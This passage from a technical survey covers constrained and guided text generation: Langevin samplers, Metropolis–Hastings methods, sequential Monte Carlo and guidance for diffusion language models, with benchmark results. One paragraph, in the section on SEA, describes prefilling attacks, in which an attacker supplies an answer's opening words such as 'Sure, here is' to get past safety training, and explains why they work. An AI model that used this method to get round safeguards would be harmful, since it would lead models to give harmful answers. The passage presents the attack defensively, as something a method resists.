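Qin and colleagues tested COLD on three tasks with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. For the task of filling in a missing sentence, crowdworkers rated 200 stories from 1 to 5. COLD scored 2.96 for overall coherence, compared with 2.87 for DeLorean, an earlier gradient-based method, and 2.70 for GPT-2 without access to the ending. The gains are small, and all three methods scored below the scale's midpoint of 3.

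In the second task, the model received a story whose premise had changed and had to rewrite the ending with as few edits as possible. COLD and DeLorean preserved the original ending about equally well (1.82 and 1.81 on a 3-point scale), but COLD's endings fitted the new premise better (2.12 against 1.92).

The third task was to write a sentence containing a given set of words. COLD covered 94.5% of the words, and NeuroLogic, a search method built for this purpose, covered 91.0%. NeuroLogic's sentences were more fluent, with a human rating of 2.53 out of 3 against COLD's 2.07. The coverage figures need some caution because both methods should have had the same sets of words, but the results imply different set sizes. NeuroLogic averaged 3.30 keywords per sentence, which at 91.0% coverage implies sets of about 3.6 words. COLD averaged 4.24, which at 94.5% coverage implies sets of about 4.5.

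Each rewritten ending took 33.6 seconds to generate.

### Sampling among real words

Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, also used Langevin dynamics, but their method, MuCoLa, moves the word vectors themselves. After every step it replaces each vector with the nearest one that belongs to a real token:

$$e \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}\big(e - \eta \nabla E(e) + \sqrt{2\eta\beta}\,\xi\big)$$

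The factor $\beta$ shrinks toward zero during the run. Without the projection, most of the low-energy results were garbled text. Word vectors are also much shorter than lists of logits for the whole vocabulary, so MuCoLa could handle 500 tokens on hardware where the logit version ran out of memory beyond about 20.

MuCoLa replaces COLD's fixed weights with thresholds. A user can ask for a toxicity probability below 0.01, for example, and the energy is

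$$E(y) = -\log p(y) + \sum_i \lambda_i \big(f_i(y) - \epsilon_i\big)$$

where a lower $f_i$ is now better and $\epsilon_i$ is its threshold. While the text breaks a constraint, its multiplier $\lambda_i$ grows and the constraint pulls harder. Once the text satisfies the constraint, $\lambda_i$ falls back toward zero and leaves only the language model's own term. This spares the user from balancing scores on different scales.

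On the kind of toxicity test where PPLM had barely helped, MuCoLa lowered the worst-of-25 score from 0.527 to 0.308, about the same as DExperts at 0.302. Its perplexity of 29.9 was closer to the unsteered model's 25.5 than DExperts' 38.2 was. In the keyword task, Kumar and colleagues report that 99.7% of MuCoLa's outputs and 94.5% of COLD's contained every keyword, though Qin and colleagues define the figure differently.

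MuCoLa failed about 90% of the time when Kumar and colleagues gave it conflicting constraints, asking for positive text containing a typically negative word, or the reverse. It was also 15 to 20 times slower than ordinary generation, and many of its 50-token outputs ended in repetition. Kumar and colleagues attribute the repetition to language models, which give repetitive text unusually high probability. MuCoLa's shrinking noise probably makes this worse, since a sampler with almost no noise tends towards the most likely text instead of typical text.

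Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Mix and Match*, did without gradients altogether. Their method masks one word of the draft, and BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, proposes a replacement. The sampler accepts the change from $x$ to $x'$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{e^{-E(x')}\; q(x_i)}{e^{-E(x)}\; q(x'_i)}\right)$$

where $q(x_i)$ and $q(x'_i)$ are BERT's probabilities for the old and new word. This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, and it corrects for BERT's preferences as well as comparing the energies.

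In the two-word example, $e^{-E}$ is $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$ for "good" and $0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07$ for "bad". Suppose BERT proposes "good" a quarter of the time and "bad" the rest. The sampler always accepts a proposed change from "bad" to "good", but accepts 8.6% of proposed changes from "good" to "bad". Over a long run it spends 79% of its time on "good" and 21% on "bad", which matches the ratio of 0.27 to 0.07.

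Since the rule needs only scores, the energy can include any classifier, or even a count of words from a list. Mireshghallah and colleagues used Mix and Match to generate 20-token continuations in 8 seconds, compared with 16 for PPLM. According to an outside classifier, 65.9% of them had the intended sentiment, compared with 57.6% of PPLM's. The figure for Mix and Match rose to 96.3% with the classifier used in the energy function, so much of the apparent success was specific to that classifier. People found Mix and Match's text more fluent than PPLM's at 12 and 20 tokens, but slightly preferred PPLM's at 50.

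One-word edits work well for turning a negative review into a positive one. They work less well for changes that need several new words at once, because the intermediate versions may be nonsense and so have high energy. In Qin and colleagues' rewriting task, Mix and Match scored far higher than COLD for staying close to the original ending but lower for fitting the new premise, which suggests that Mix and Match often got stuck near the original.

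### Do these methods sample from their target?

If Metropolis–Hastings proposals can eventually reach every text, the share of time the sampler spends on each text is guaranteed to approach that text's target probability, though this may take impractically long. The Langevin methods lose this guarantee for several reasons.

Step size is one source of error. For the simple energy $E(x) = x^2/2$, the target is a bell curve with a variance of 1, but Langevin dynamics with step size $\eta$ settles on one with a variance of $1/(1 - \eta/2)$. A step size of 0.1 gives a variance of 1.05, which is close enough for most purposes. A step size of 1 gives a variance of 2, and with a step size of 2 or more the sampler never settles. An accept-or-reject test after each step would remove this error, but neither COLD nor MuCoLa uses one.

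COLD also sets its noise independently of its step size. Noise matched to its step size of 0.1 would have a standard deviation of about 0.45 throughout. COLD instead lowers its noise setting from 1 to 0.01, so its last 500 steps are close to plain gradient descent.

Converting soft tokens into words changes the distribution again. In the two-word example without noise, the weight on "good" settles at about 0.62, where the fluency and sentiment terms balance. Choosing the word with the higher logit then gives "good" every time, although "bad" has a probability of about one in five under the target distribution.

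MuCoLa's projection keeps the sampler on real words, but *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2023) identifies a different problem that it creates. The target distribution depends only on the energies of real texts, and the slopes at those texts can vary independently of the energies. For example, if "bad" is at $-1$ and "good" is at $+1$ on a line, adding $c(1 - x^2)$ to the energy function leaves the energy of both words unchanged. The target therefore stays the same, but the slope changes by $2c$ at "bad" and $-2c$ at "good", so MuCoLa behaves differently.

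Du and colleagues confirmed this in a toy language model small enough for them to compute everything exactly. COLD's distribution was far from the target. MuCoLa's came fairly close for some step sizes but never matched it.

In *Structured Voronoi Sampling*, Amini, Du and Cotterell (2023) tried to repair the gradient approach by giving each token the region of points closer to its vector than to any other token's. They spread each token's probability over its region, so every point corresponds to a token. Their sampler moves through this space with momentum. When it reaches a border where the energy jumps by $\Delta U$, it crosses if the square of its momentum toward the border exceeds $2\Delta U$ and bounces back otherwise.

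This would be exact if the sampler used the true size of each region. Computing those sizes in high dimensions is infeasible, so Amini and colleagues assume they are all equal, which isn't true of real language models. Du and colleagues therefore count this sampler as unfaithful too. Their own method replaces words directly instead of moving through a continuous space. It uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement would lower the energy, draws one at random, favouring large reductions and nearby words, and then applies the Metropolis–Hastings test.

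They also considered dropping the test and relying on very small steps. For a class of simple energies, they proved that the sampler then approaches the right distribution as the step size $\alpha$ shrinks, but the time needed grows at least as fast as $\exp(c/\alpha)$ for some constant $c$. Words are a fixed distance apart, so a sampler with tiny steps almost always proposes the word it already has.

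Both papers compared samplers on restaurant reviews for a chosen type of food, using a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on such reviews:

| Method | Right food type | Perplexity | Distinct-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 12% | 5.10 | 0.40 |
| MuCoLa | 58% | 33.09 | 0.26 |
| Structured Voronoi Sampling | 92% | 13.9 | 0.22 |
| Du and colleagues' sampler | 99% | 5.17 | 0.20 |

Du and colleagues point out that a faithful sampler would not necessarily have done better. People tune approximate methods until they work, and an error in sampling can happen to improve the text. Here the faithful sampler hit the target almost every time, and its text was nearly as fluent as unsteered text, so MuCoLa's poor perplexity seems to come from the sampling rather than the energy function. But the result covers 140 sentences of 20 tokens in one narrow domain, and the steered text had only half the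 word variety of the unsteered. Some loss of variety is natural when every review in a group must be about the same kind of food.

### Langevin steps on current-scale models

These experiments used GPT-2 and BERT, and are now mostly of historical interest. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao et al., 2025) revived the idea in a simpler form and applied it to Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The target is the reward-weighted distribution $q^*$, so the energy has two terms, $-\log p(y)$ for the base model and $-\alpha\, r(y)$ for a reward model, where $\alpha$ is $1/\lambda$.

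Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA) starts with the logits of a response the base model has generated and changes them with Langevin steps. On the forward pass, the models receive the word with the highest logit at each position rather than a blend of words. Only the gradient calculation treats the choice as if it had been soft.

The usual alternative is best-of-$N$ reranking, which keeps the highest-reward response out of $N$. It depends on the base model producing a good answer by chance. If 1% of the model's answers are good, 64 attempts include at least one only 47% of the time. SEA can move toward an answer that the base model would rarely write.

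Yuan and colleagues tested SEA on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. The 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful responses to 14.42% of them. Best-of-64 reduced this to 8.85%, and SEA reduced it to 3.85%. SEA took 9.2 seconds per response with four parallel runs of 50 steps, compared with 7.3 seconds for best-of-64. With ten steps, SEA took 5.8 seconds and the harmful rate was 4.04%.

The gain was much larger for a 1-billion-parameter model, where the rate fell from 65.96% to 5.58%, compared with 43.85% for best-of-64. SEA also raised an instruction-tuned model of the same size from 27.5% to 32% accuracy on competition mathematics, or nine more correct answers out of 200.

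The harmful rate doesn't measure whether a response is useful. In one of the paper's own tests, SEA still reduced the 1-billion-parameter model's harmful rate from 65.96% to 19.62% with the reward term removed. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the extra exploration that random steps provide. The drop could also have occurred because changing the logits damaged some responses so badly that they no longer answered the harmful request.

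SEA seems to work mainly as an optimiser, despite its Langevin formula. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they run fewer steps than the sampler typically needs to converge. Removing the noise raised the harmful rate only from 5.58% to 6.73%, a difference of six requests. The results are therefore good evidence that reward gradients can improve whole responses, but little evidence that the improved responses follow the reweighted distribution.

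Revising the whole response at once also helps against prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the first few words of the answer, such as "Sure, here is". Safety training tends to act mostly on the first few tokens, so when the attacker supplies them, the model often continues with the harmful answer. SEA raised the probability of words like "cannot" and "illegal" at every position. On 50 harmful requests, the attack never succeeded against the instruction-tuned 1-billion-parameter model with SEA, while best-of-$N$ became less safe as the attacker supplied more words.

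*Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently* (2025) uses Langevin steps guided by a learned energy to refine the hidden vectors in which a model carries out intermediate reasoning. Because these vectors never have to become words, the method avoids the rounding problem, though the errors from finite steps remain.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

It's also possible to aim at a whole-text target while still writing from left to right. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps several partial texts, called particles, and moves computation toward the promising ones. It needs no gradients or soft tokens, and each round has up to three parts:

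1. Extend every particle by a token drawn from a proposal distribution $r$, often the base model or a constrained version of it.
2. Multiply the particle's weight by $\psi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) / r(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $\psi$ is the score that the target gives the new token.
3. If the weights have become too unequal, resample, which means drawing a new set of particles in proportion to the weights. Strong particles get copied and weak ones disappear.

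The usual measure of inequality is the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i W_i^2$, where the weights $W_i$ add up to 1. For ten particles, it is 10 when the weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight.

Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) used this in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* to fix a common problem with strict formats. Programs that need valid code or data usually block every token that would immediately break a rule, which can lead the model into a dead end. For example, if no word may have more than five letters, "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" breaks no rule yet, but it has no good continuation.

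Suppose the base model chooses opening A 90% of the time and opening B 10% of the time. After A, 1% of the next-token probability goes to permitted tokens, while after B all of it does. Blocking forbidden tokens leaves A at 90%, but if everything after that is permitted, A's correct share is $0.009/(0.009 + 0.1)$, or about 8%. With ten particles, nine would typically start with A and get a weight of 0.01 each, and one would start with B and get a weight of 1. The effective sample size is about 1.2, so the sampler resamples, and most of the new particles are copies of the one that started with B.

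The weight here is the total probability of all permitted tokens. Computing it exactly means checking a vocabulary that may exceed 100,000 tokens, so Lipkin and colleagues estimate it. They draw tokens, discarding invalid ones, until they find two valid ones. The estimate is $(1 - \psi_0)/(n + 1)$, where $\psi_0$ is the total probability of the tokens discarded before the first valid one and $n$ is the number discarded overall. It is right on average, which is enough for sequential Monte Carlo, and typically requires checking only two or three tokens.

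They tested this with five particles on Llama 3.1 8B, using the instruction-tuned version except for goal inference:

| Task | Base model | Blocking tokens only | Sequential Monte Carlo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured data (JSON) | 68.3% | 78.1% | 90.3% |
| Goal inference | 3.2% | 18% | 52.8% |
| Database queries | 53.0% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| Pattern matching | 57.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The gain depends on how often blocking leads to dead ends. In pattern matching, the checker permits a prefix only if some valid text can complete it, and the extra particles didn't help. Goal inference, in which the model translates a description of a goal into a formal planning language, improved the most. The checker for that task simulates the correct plan, so it uses information about the answer that many applications wouldn't have. Sequential Monte Carlo took 10.5 seconds per JSON document, compared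 with 2.4 for the base model.

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that the method's estimate of the target distribution is biased for any finite number of particles but approaches the true distribution as the number grows. Resampling can also leave many copies of the same text. *Sampling for Quality* (2026), which applies the method to rewards, follows resampling with Metropolis–Hastings edits to make the copies differ again.

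If a reward is not very informative until the text is complete, the sampler may discard the beginning of an excellent answer unless it has look-ahead estimates. Particles can also be whole drafts with some words masked, rather than left-to-right prefixes. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses such drafts and weights them by the model's own confidence as the sampler fills in the masked words.

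## Guiding diffusion language models

COLD and MuCoLa revise whole drafts, but they use language models trained only to continue finished text. A diffusion language model instead learns to revise, because it is trained to repair real text that has been corrupted. To write new text, it starts from pure noise and repairs it in many small steps, and a classifier can influence the whole text at every step.

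### Corrupting text and restoring it

Image diffusion models learn to remove noise, meaning small random changes to pixel values. Words can't be changed by small amounts like this, so researchers have defined noise for text in two ways.

Continuous diffusion turns each token into a vector and adds Gaussian noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

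Here $x_0$ denotes the clean vectors, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ increases. A network receives $x_t$ and learns to predict $x_0$. Generation starts with random vectors at the highest noise level. Each step estimates $x_0$, then adds back slightly less noise than before, until the vectors are clean enough to turn into words. This resembles Langevin dynamics, except that the noise shrinks on a schedule used in training.

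Discrete diffusion works on the tokens themselves. The most common version replaces each token with a blank, or mask, with probability $t$. "The meal was not to be missed" might become "The ___ was ___ ___ be ___", and the network learns to fill the gaps. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, point out that this is how BERT learned, except that the share of blanks varies from example to example. Writing $z_t$ for the damaged text, training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the original:

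$$\log p(x) \geq \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{z_t}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\log p_\theta(x \mid z_t)\Big]$$

To generate text, the model starts with nothing but blanks, predicts all of them, keeps the predictions it is most confident about and repeats.

Diffusion models work on every position at once, which suits requirements that apply to the whole text. To write exactly 14 words, a left-to-right model must start working toward an ending several words in advance, while a diffusion model has all 14 positions available from the first step. If an early phrase comes out one word too long for a required sentence structure, the diffusion model can still shorten what follows.

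Plain masked diffusion lacks part of this advantage because it cannot revise a token once it has filled it in, as Yu, Li and Wang (2025) explain in *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models*. One remedy is remasking, which turns some filled positions back into blanks. Another is uniform-state diffusion, which uses random words instead of blanks as noise, so any word might be wrong and the model can change it at any step. Kuleshov and colleagues report that plain masked diffusion scored 0.04 on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text and has a maximum of 1. Remasking scored 0.40 with 1,024 steps and 0.66 with 4,096, while an ordinary left-to-right model scored 0.76.

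### Bayes' rule at every denoising step

Let $c$ be the condition we want the text to meet. Bayes' rule gives the conditional version of one denoising step:

$$p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \propto p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\; p(c \mid x_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The vectors $x_t$ are only a noisier copy of $x_{t-1}$, so they add no information about $c$, and the last factor simplifies to $p(c \mid x_{t-1})$. Taking logarithms and then slopes turns the product into a sum:

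$$\nabla \log p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \nabla \log p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) + \gamma\, \nabla \log p(c \mid x_{t-1})$$

This is classifier guidance. Bayes' rule corresponds to $\gamma = 1$, and larger values steer harder.

In continuous diffusion, each unguided step draws from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If the classifier's log-probability has a roughly constant slope $g$ across that curve, guidance shifts the mean to $\mu + \gamma\sigma^2 g$ and leaves the variance unchanged. With $\mu = 0.1$, $\sigma^2 = 0.2$, $g = 1.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, the mean moves from 0.1 to 0.4.

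The classifier has to score partly denoised text, so it trains on examples with every level of noise. This avoids a weakness of PPLM, whose classifier was trained only on real sentences. Training on noisy text also provides the look-ahead that a left-to-right method lacks. Because the labels describe the clean text, the classifier's output for a noisy draft estimates the probability that the finished text will meet the condition.

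With $\gamma = 1$ and perfect models, the finished texts follow $p(x \mid c)$ exactly. With other values of $\gamma$, they generally don't follow the base distribution reweighted by $p(c \mid x)^\gamma$. Suppose $\gamma = 2$, and one draft will certainly become a text that scores 0.5, while another is equally likely to become a text that scores 1 or 0. The classifier gives both drafts 0.5, so both get a weight of 0.25. But the second draft's average squared score is 0.5, so a sampler for the reweighted distribution should give it twice the weight of the first.

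### Diffusion-LM

The first continuous diffusion model built for steerable text was small. Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, trained an 80-million-parameter transformer from scratch, in one version on 50,000 restaurant reviews and in another on 98,000 five-sentence stories. It handles 64 tokens at a time and generates as follows:

1. It starts with a random vector for each position. The model's word vectors are short, with 16 numbers for reviews and 128 for stories, and it learns them together with the denoising network.
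2. The network estimates the clean vectors from the noisy ones.
3. A clamping step replaces each estimate with the vector of the nearest real word. The model then adds noise back to reach the next, slightly lower, noise level.
4. Three gradient steps adjust the new vectors to increase $\lambda \log p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) + \log p(c \mid x_{t-1})$.
5. After the last denoising step, a softmax at each position picks the most probable word.

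Early versions often ended with vectors that lay between words. Training the network to predict $x_0$ directly, instead of the noise or the next step, reduced this problem because the target in every training example was then an exact word vector. Clamping reduces it further during generation.

The weight $\lambda$ in step 4 keeps the text fluent. In the bell-curve approximation, the objective peaks at $\mu + \sigma^2 g / \lambda$, so $1/\lambda$ corresponds to $\gamma$. However, step 4 climbs toward that peak instead of drawing a random point around it. Li and colleagues describe the result as a balance between sampling from the target and maximising it.

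The experiments covered five kinds of control on restaurant reviews, with 200 targets for each and 50 samples per target. The targets were a particular detail (such as a five-star rating), a sequence of parts of speech, a full syntax tree, a phrase type at a given position, and a length to within two words. One set of baselines used left-to-right models trained with GPT-2's design and steered with PPLM or FUDGE, which reweights each next token by a prediction of how the finished text will turn out. The other used GPT-2 fine-tuned separately for each task.

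| Target | PPLM | FUDGE | Diffusion-LM | Fine-tuned, sampling | Fine-tuned, beam search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detail | 9.9 | 69.9 | 81.2 | 72.5 | 89.9 |
| Parts of speech | – | 27.0 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 93.0 |
| Syntax tree | – | 17.9 | 86.0 | 64.8 | 76.4 |
| Phrase type | – | 54.2 | 93.8 | 26.3 | 54.4 |
| Length | – | 46.9 | 99.9 | 98.1 | 100.0 |

PPLM has only one entry because its classifier has no information about word positions, which the other four tasks require. FUDGE did reasonably well on details but poorly on structure. One wrong word early in the sentence makes its predictor score every continuation badly, and FUDGE can't go back to fix the word. Diffusion-LM could adapt to errors. In one sample, a phrase was one word too long for the required tree, and the model dropped a conjunction so that the rest of the sentence still matched.

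Diffusion-LM even beat the fine-tuned models on syntax trees and phrase types, though its text wasn't always more fluent. When Li and colleagues asked for both a detail and a syntax tree, it met the two requirements 69.8% and 74.8% of the time, compared with 61.7% and 15.4% for FUDGE. But its fluency score was much worse than FUDGE's (5.92 against 3.52, where lower is better).

On the missing-sentence task, Diffusion-LM scored 7.1 and COLD 1.8 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences an output shares with human answers. But Diffusion-LM had trained on the same kind of story. A left-to-right model, trained on those stories to write the middle sentence last, scored 6.7, and human raters found no significant difference between it and Diffusion-LM. So training data probably accounts for most of the gap with COLD.

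Steering Diffusion-LM was 60 times faster than using PPLM, but even without steering, Diffusion-LM took seven times as long as a left-to-right model to generate text. It was also a weaker language model, with a loss of up to 2.28 on reviews compared with 1.77 for an equivalent transformer.

### Guidance for discrete tokens

Later diffusion language models mostly moved to discrete noise, where the gradient formula doesn't apply. Schiff, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models*, go back to the product of probabilities. Let $z_t$ be the current text, $z_s$ the slightly cleaner text that follows it and $y$ the desired property:

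$$p^\gamma(z_s \mid z_t, y) \propto p(z_s \mid z_t)\; p(y \mid z_s, z_t)^\gamma$$

Normalising over a single token means adding up one term for each of the $N$ words in the vocabulary. For a sequence of $L$ tokens, the sum has $N^L$ terms, which is far too many to compute.

Schiff and colleagues therefore assume that the guided choices at different positions are independent, given the current text. The rule for position $\ell$ becomes

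$$p^\gamma(z_s^{\ell} \mid z_t, y) \propto p(z_s^{\ell} \mid z_t)\; p(y \mid \tilde z)^\gamma$$

where $\tilde z$ is the current text with only the word at position $\ell$ changed. This needs $N \times L$ classifier scores per step instead of $N^L$. With 10,000 words and 64 positions that's still 640,000, so they also offer an approximation that estimates all the scores from the classifier's gradient in one forward and one backward pass.

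The independence assumption can make guidance suppress acceptable text. Suppose the last two words of "The meal was ___ ___" are blank. The classifier scores each word while the other position is still blank, so it rates "not" in the first position and "bad" in the second as negative. Guidance toward positive text then suppresses both words, although "not bad" would have been fine. The problem shrinks if the model fills only a few positions per step, because the classifier then scores later words with the earlier ones in place.

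*Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models* (Nisonoff, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) avoids the assumption by treating time as continuous. At most one token changes at any instant, so only texts that differ from the current one by a single token need a score. Practical samplers take finite steps, in which several tokens may change, which reintroduces some error.

### Guidance without a classifier

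Classifier-free guidance gets the classifier's information from the diffusion model itself. Bayes' rule says that $p(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x \mid y)/p(x)$. Putting this ratio in place of the classifier gives

$$p_\gamma(x \mid y) \propto p(x)\left(\frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(x)}\right)^{\gamma} = p(x \mid y)^\gamma\, p(x)^{1-\gamma}$$

A single network can supply both probabilities if it is trained with the condition $y$ randomly left out. It then runs twice at each denoising step, once with the condition and once without. The rule adds $\gamma - 1$ times the difference between the two runs' logits to the conditional logits, much as DExperts adds the difference between the logits of its two small models.

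Suppose "The meal was ___" has three possible endings and the condition is that the review is positive:

| $\gamma$ | bad | good | sublime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no condition) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 1 (ordinary conditional model) | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The condition makes "good" 1.7 times as likely and "sublime" five times as likely. Each increase of 1 in $\gamma$ multiplies the weights by the same factors again, before normalising. Moderate guidance removes "bad", but strong guidance also replaces "good" with the rarer "sublime", because "sublime" is more distinctive of positive reviews. A model that makes such choices at every position can meet the condition and still produce strange text.

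*Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025) compares this rule, which Schiff and colleagues proposed, with an earlier one by Nisonoff and colleagues that blends the rates at which tokens change. Both rules require a model that has learned to respond to the condition. In an instruction-following model, the condition is usually the whole prompt, so guidance makes the model follow it more strongly. Papers use different scales for guidance strength, so values of $\gamma$ below follow the table's convention, where 1 means no extra guidance.

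### Edits that later steps undo

Because a diffusion language model can revise the whole text, a later denoising step can undo a change made by classifier guidance. Kim and Do (2025) call this update-forgetting in *Don't Let It Fade*. In one sentiment experiment, guidance had put the word "clean" into a text, and a later denoising step changed it to "dirty".

They measured it in TESS, a diffusion model that adds noise to vocabulary scores at each position. After each guided update, they identified the five tokens with the largest classifier gradients and checked whether the next denoising step changed them. The classifier's confidence in the desired sentiment fell by 3 to 4% on average between updates, and often by more than 10% when most of the five tokens had changed. Texts whose tokens changed more from step to step also had higher perplexity. The reported correlation of 0.86 is for groups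 of samples, and averaging within groups makes it look stronger than it is for individual texts.

Their remedy gives each token its own timestep. A diffusion model changes a token less when the timestep tells it that the token is already fairly clean. Let $\hat g_i$ be token $i$'s gradient size, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the text. Its timestep is

$$t_i = \alpha t + (1-\alpha)(1-\hat g_i)\,t$$

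With $t = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the token that influences the classifier most gets a timestep of 60, and the one that influences it least gets 100. Important tokens settle early, and the model fits the rest of the text around them.

The complete system, with 330 million parameters and 200 steps, produced the intended sentiment 94.7% of the time at a perplexity of 20.5. TESS managed 71.1% and 31.7 with 1,000 steps, and DExperts 83.2% and 31.8. In detoxification, average toxicity was 12.2 against 14.6 for TESS, and maximum toxicity was 26.0 against 32.3. (The paper's abstract mislabels two of these figures, giving 12.2 as the maximum toxicity and 26.0 as the perplexity.)

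Token-specific timesteps account for only a small part of the gain in accuracy. Kim and Do also fine-tuned their model to work with fewer steps, and adding token-specific timesteps to that version raised its accuracy from 83.5% to 85.9% at 50 steps. At 1,000 steps, accuracy rose from 92.2% to 92.6%. Adding the timesteps to Diffusion-LM raised its accuracy from 72.8% to 75.6%. The effect on fluency was sometimes much larger. In a detoxification test with 200 steps, a version without the few-step fine-tuning had a perplexity of 630 with uniform timesteps and 71 with token-specific ones. So update-forgetting seems to be real, but preventing it helps readability more than it helps achieve the target sentiment.

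### When to guide, and when to stop

Most users pick one guidance strength and keep it throughout generation. In *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026) used reinforcement learning to find a schedule for varying the strength in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. They trained only a small policy network and kept LLaDA's weights fixed.

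At 30 points during 60 denoising steps, the policy chose one of 13 strengths from $\gamma = 1$ to $\gamma = 4$. Its input was five numbers: the fraction of steps completed, the share of tokens still blank, progress on the task, the previous strength and the model's average confidence. It received a reward only for the finished text, based on task success, fluency and, where relevant, preserved meaning. After training, Zhou and Van de Cruys averaged its choices over many runs to get one fixed schedule per task. The schedule they tested is therefore open-loop, although the policy was closed-loop during training.

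| Task | Success, best fixed strength | Success, learned schedule | Perplexity, fixed | Perplexity, learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Include ten keywords | 71.4% | 74.6% | 61.3 | 56.2 |
| Shorten to 40–80% of length | 76.0% | 92.8% | 301.9 | 205.6 |
| Positive to negative | 99.0% | 99.4% | 184.7 | 145.2 |
| Negative to positive | 32.8% | 40.2% | 137.2 | 110.1 |

Each test set had 500 examples. The improvement on keywords was 16 sentences, which could be chance, and a simple rising schedule reached 73.8%. The improvement on length was 84 sentences, and the best hand-designed schedule reached only 87.2%, with a perplexity of 379. The reward used the same kinds of score as the evaluation, so some of the gain may come from fitting the scorers, though a schedule of 30 numbers shared by all inputs has little capacity to fit them.

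The shape of the best schedule depended on the attribute. For keywords and length, guidance rose through the first half and then fell. For sentiment, it started strong (about $\gamma = 3.5$ when turning positive text negative) and declined. A plausible reason is that the overall tone settles early, while a length limit depends on structure that takes longer to form.

Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, asked how early guidance could stop altogether. They ran LLaDA-Instruct on 13 kinds of task with 200 prompts each, writing 64 tokens in 64 steps at $\gamma = 3$. For each prompt they guided the first part of generation, switched to $\gamma = 1$ for the rest, and repeated this for seven switching points between 5% and 60% of the way through. Let $S(t)$ be the chance of success when guidance stops at step $t$, and $T$ the last step. The commitment horizon is

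$$a^* = \inf\{t : S(s) \geq S(T) - \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } s \geq t\}$$

or the earliest point after which stopping costs no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

Every kind of task included some prompts that succeeded without extra guidance, some that needed it, some that did worse with it and some that failed either way. Where an early stopping point existed, it usually came well before the text was complete. At the median stopping point, 70% of positions were still blank in keyword tasks, 78% in length tasks and 55% in sentiment tasks.

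Stopping guidance at each prompt's own horizon matched full guidance on all 13 tasks, within a margin of 3 percentage points. On sentiment it did better, at 70.8% against 66.6%, so late guidance was doing harm there. The overall result is weaker than it sounds, because the comparison kept guidance on to the end for any prompt that had no safe stopping point among those tested. That applied to between 4% and 49% of prompts in 12 tasks, and to every prompt in the other, where even full guidance succeeded only 6% of the time.

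A short derivation explains why guidance can lose its effect. Let $q$ be the chance of eventual success from each possible next state if guidance stopped there, and $\delta$ the difference between the logits with and without the prompt. For weak guidance, one guided step changes the chance of success by about

$$(\gamma - 1)\,\mathrm{Cov}(\delta, q)$$

Suppose two next words are equally likely, with success chances of 0.9 and 0.5, and $\delta$ is $+1$ for the better word and $-1$ for the other. The covariance is 0.2, so $\gamma = 1.1$ raises the chance of success from 0.70 to about 0.72. If both words lead to success 70% of the time, the covariance is zero and guidance at that step does not change the chance of success. If $\delta$ is larger for the worse word, guidance lowers the chance of success.

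The horizon is hard to use in practice because measuring it takes many trial completions of each prompt. A predictor based on the model's confidence worked about as well, but only on the kinds of task it had trained on. Using a later stopping point, fixed for each task, raised the success rate by 11.6 points over stopping at the measured horizon, but took about 75 network evaluations per text instead of 43.

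The same experiments show that masked models succeed less often when they never revise the positions they have filled. Using 396 prompts, Zhou and colleagues turned three filled positions back into blanks in failed attempts, then resumed guided generation. Success rose from 23% to about 40% when they did this early. Choosing the positions with a compute-intensive search worked no better than choosing by the model's confidence, so being able to reopen positions seems to matter more than which ones are chosen.

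### Probe guidance

Guidance can also improve text when no condition is given. In autoguidance, a method from image generation, a strong model and a weaker version of it both predict the clean result, and the sampler moves further in the direction from the weak prediction to the strong one. The weak model normally has to run separately, which about doubles the computation.

Dilip, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Language Flow*, replace the weak model with a probe, a small network that reads the main model's hidden states at an early layer and predicts the clean text from them. If $x^s$ is the full model's prediction and $x^w$ the probe's, the guided prediction is

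$$x_{\text{guided}} = x^s + (\lambda - 1)(x^s - x^w)$$

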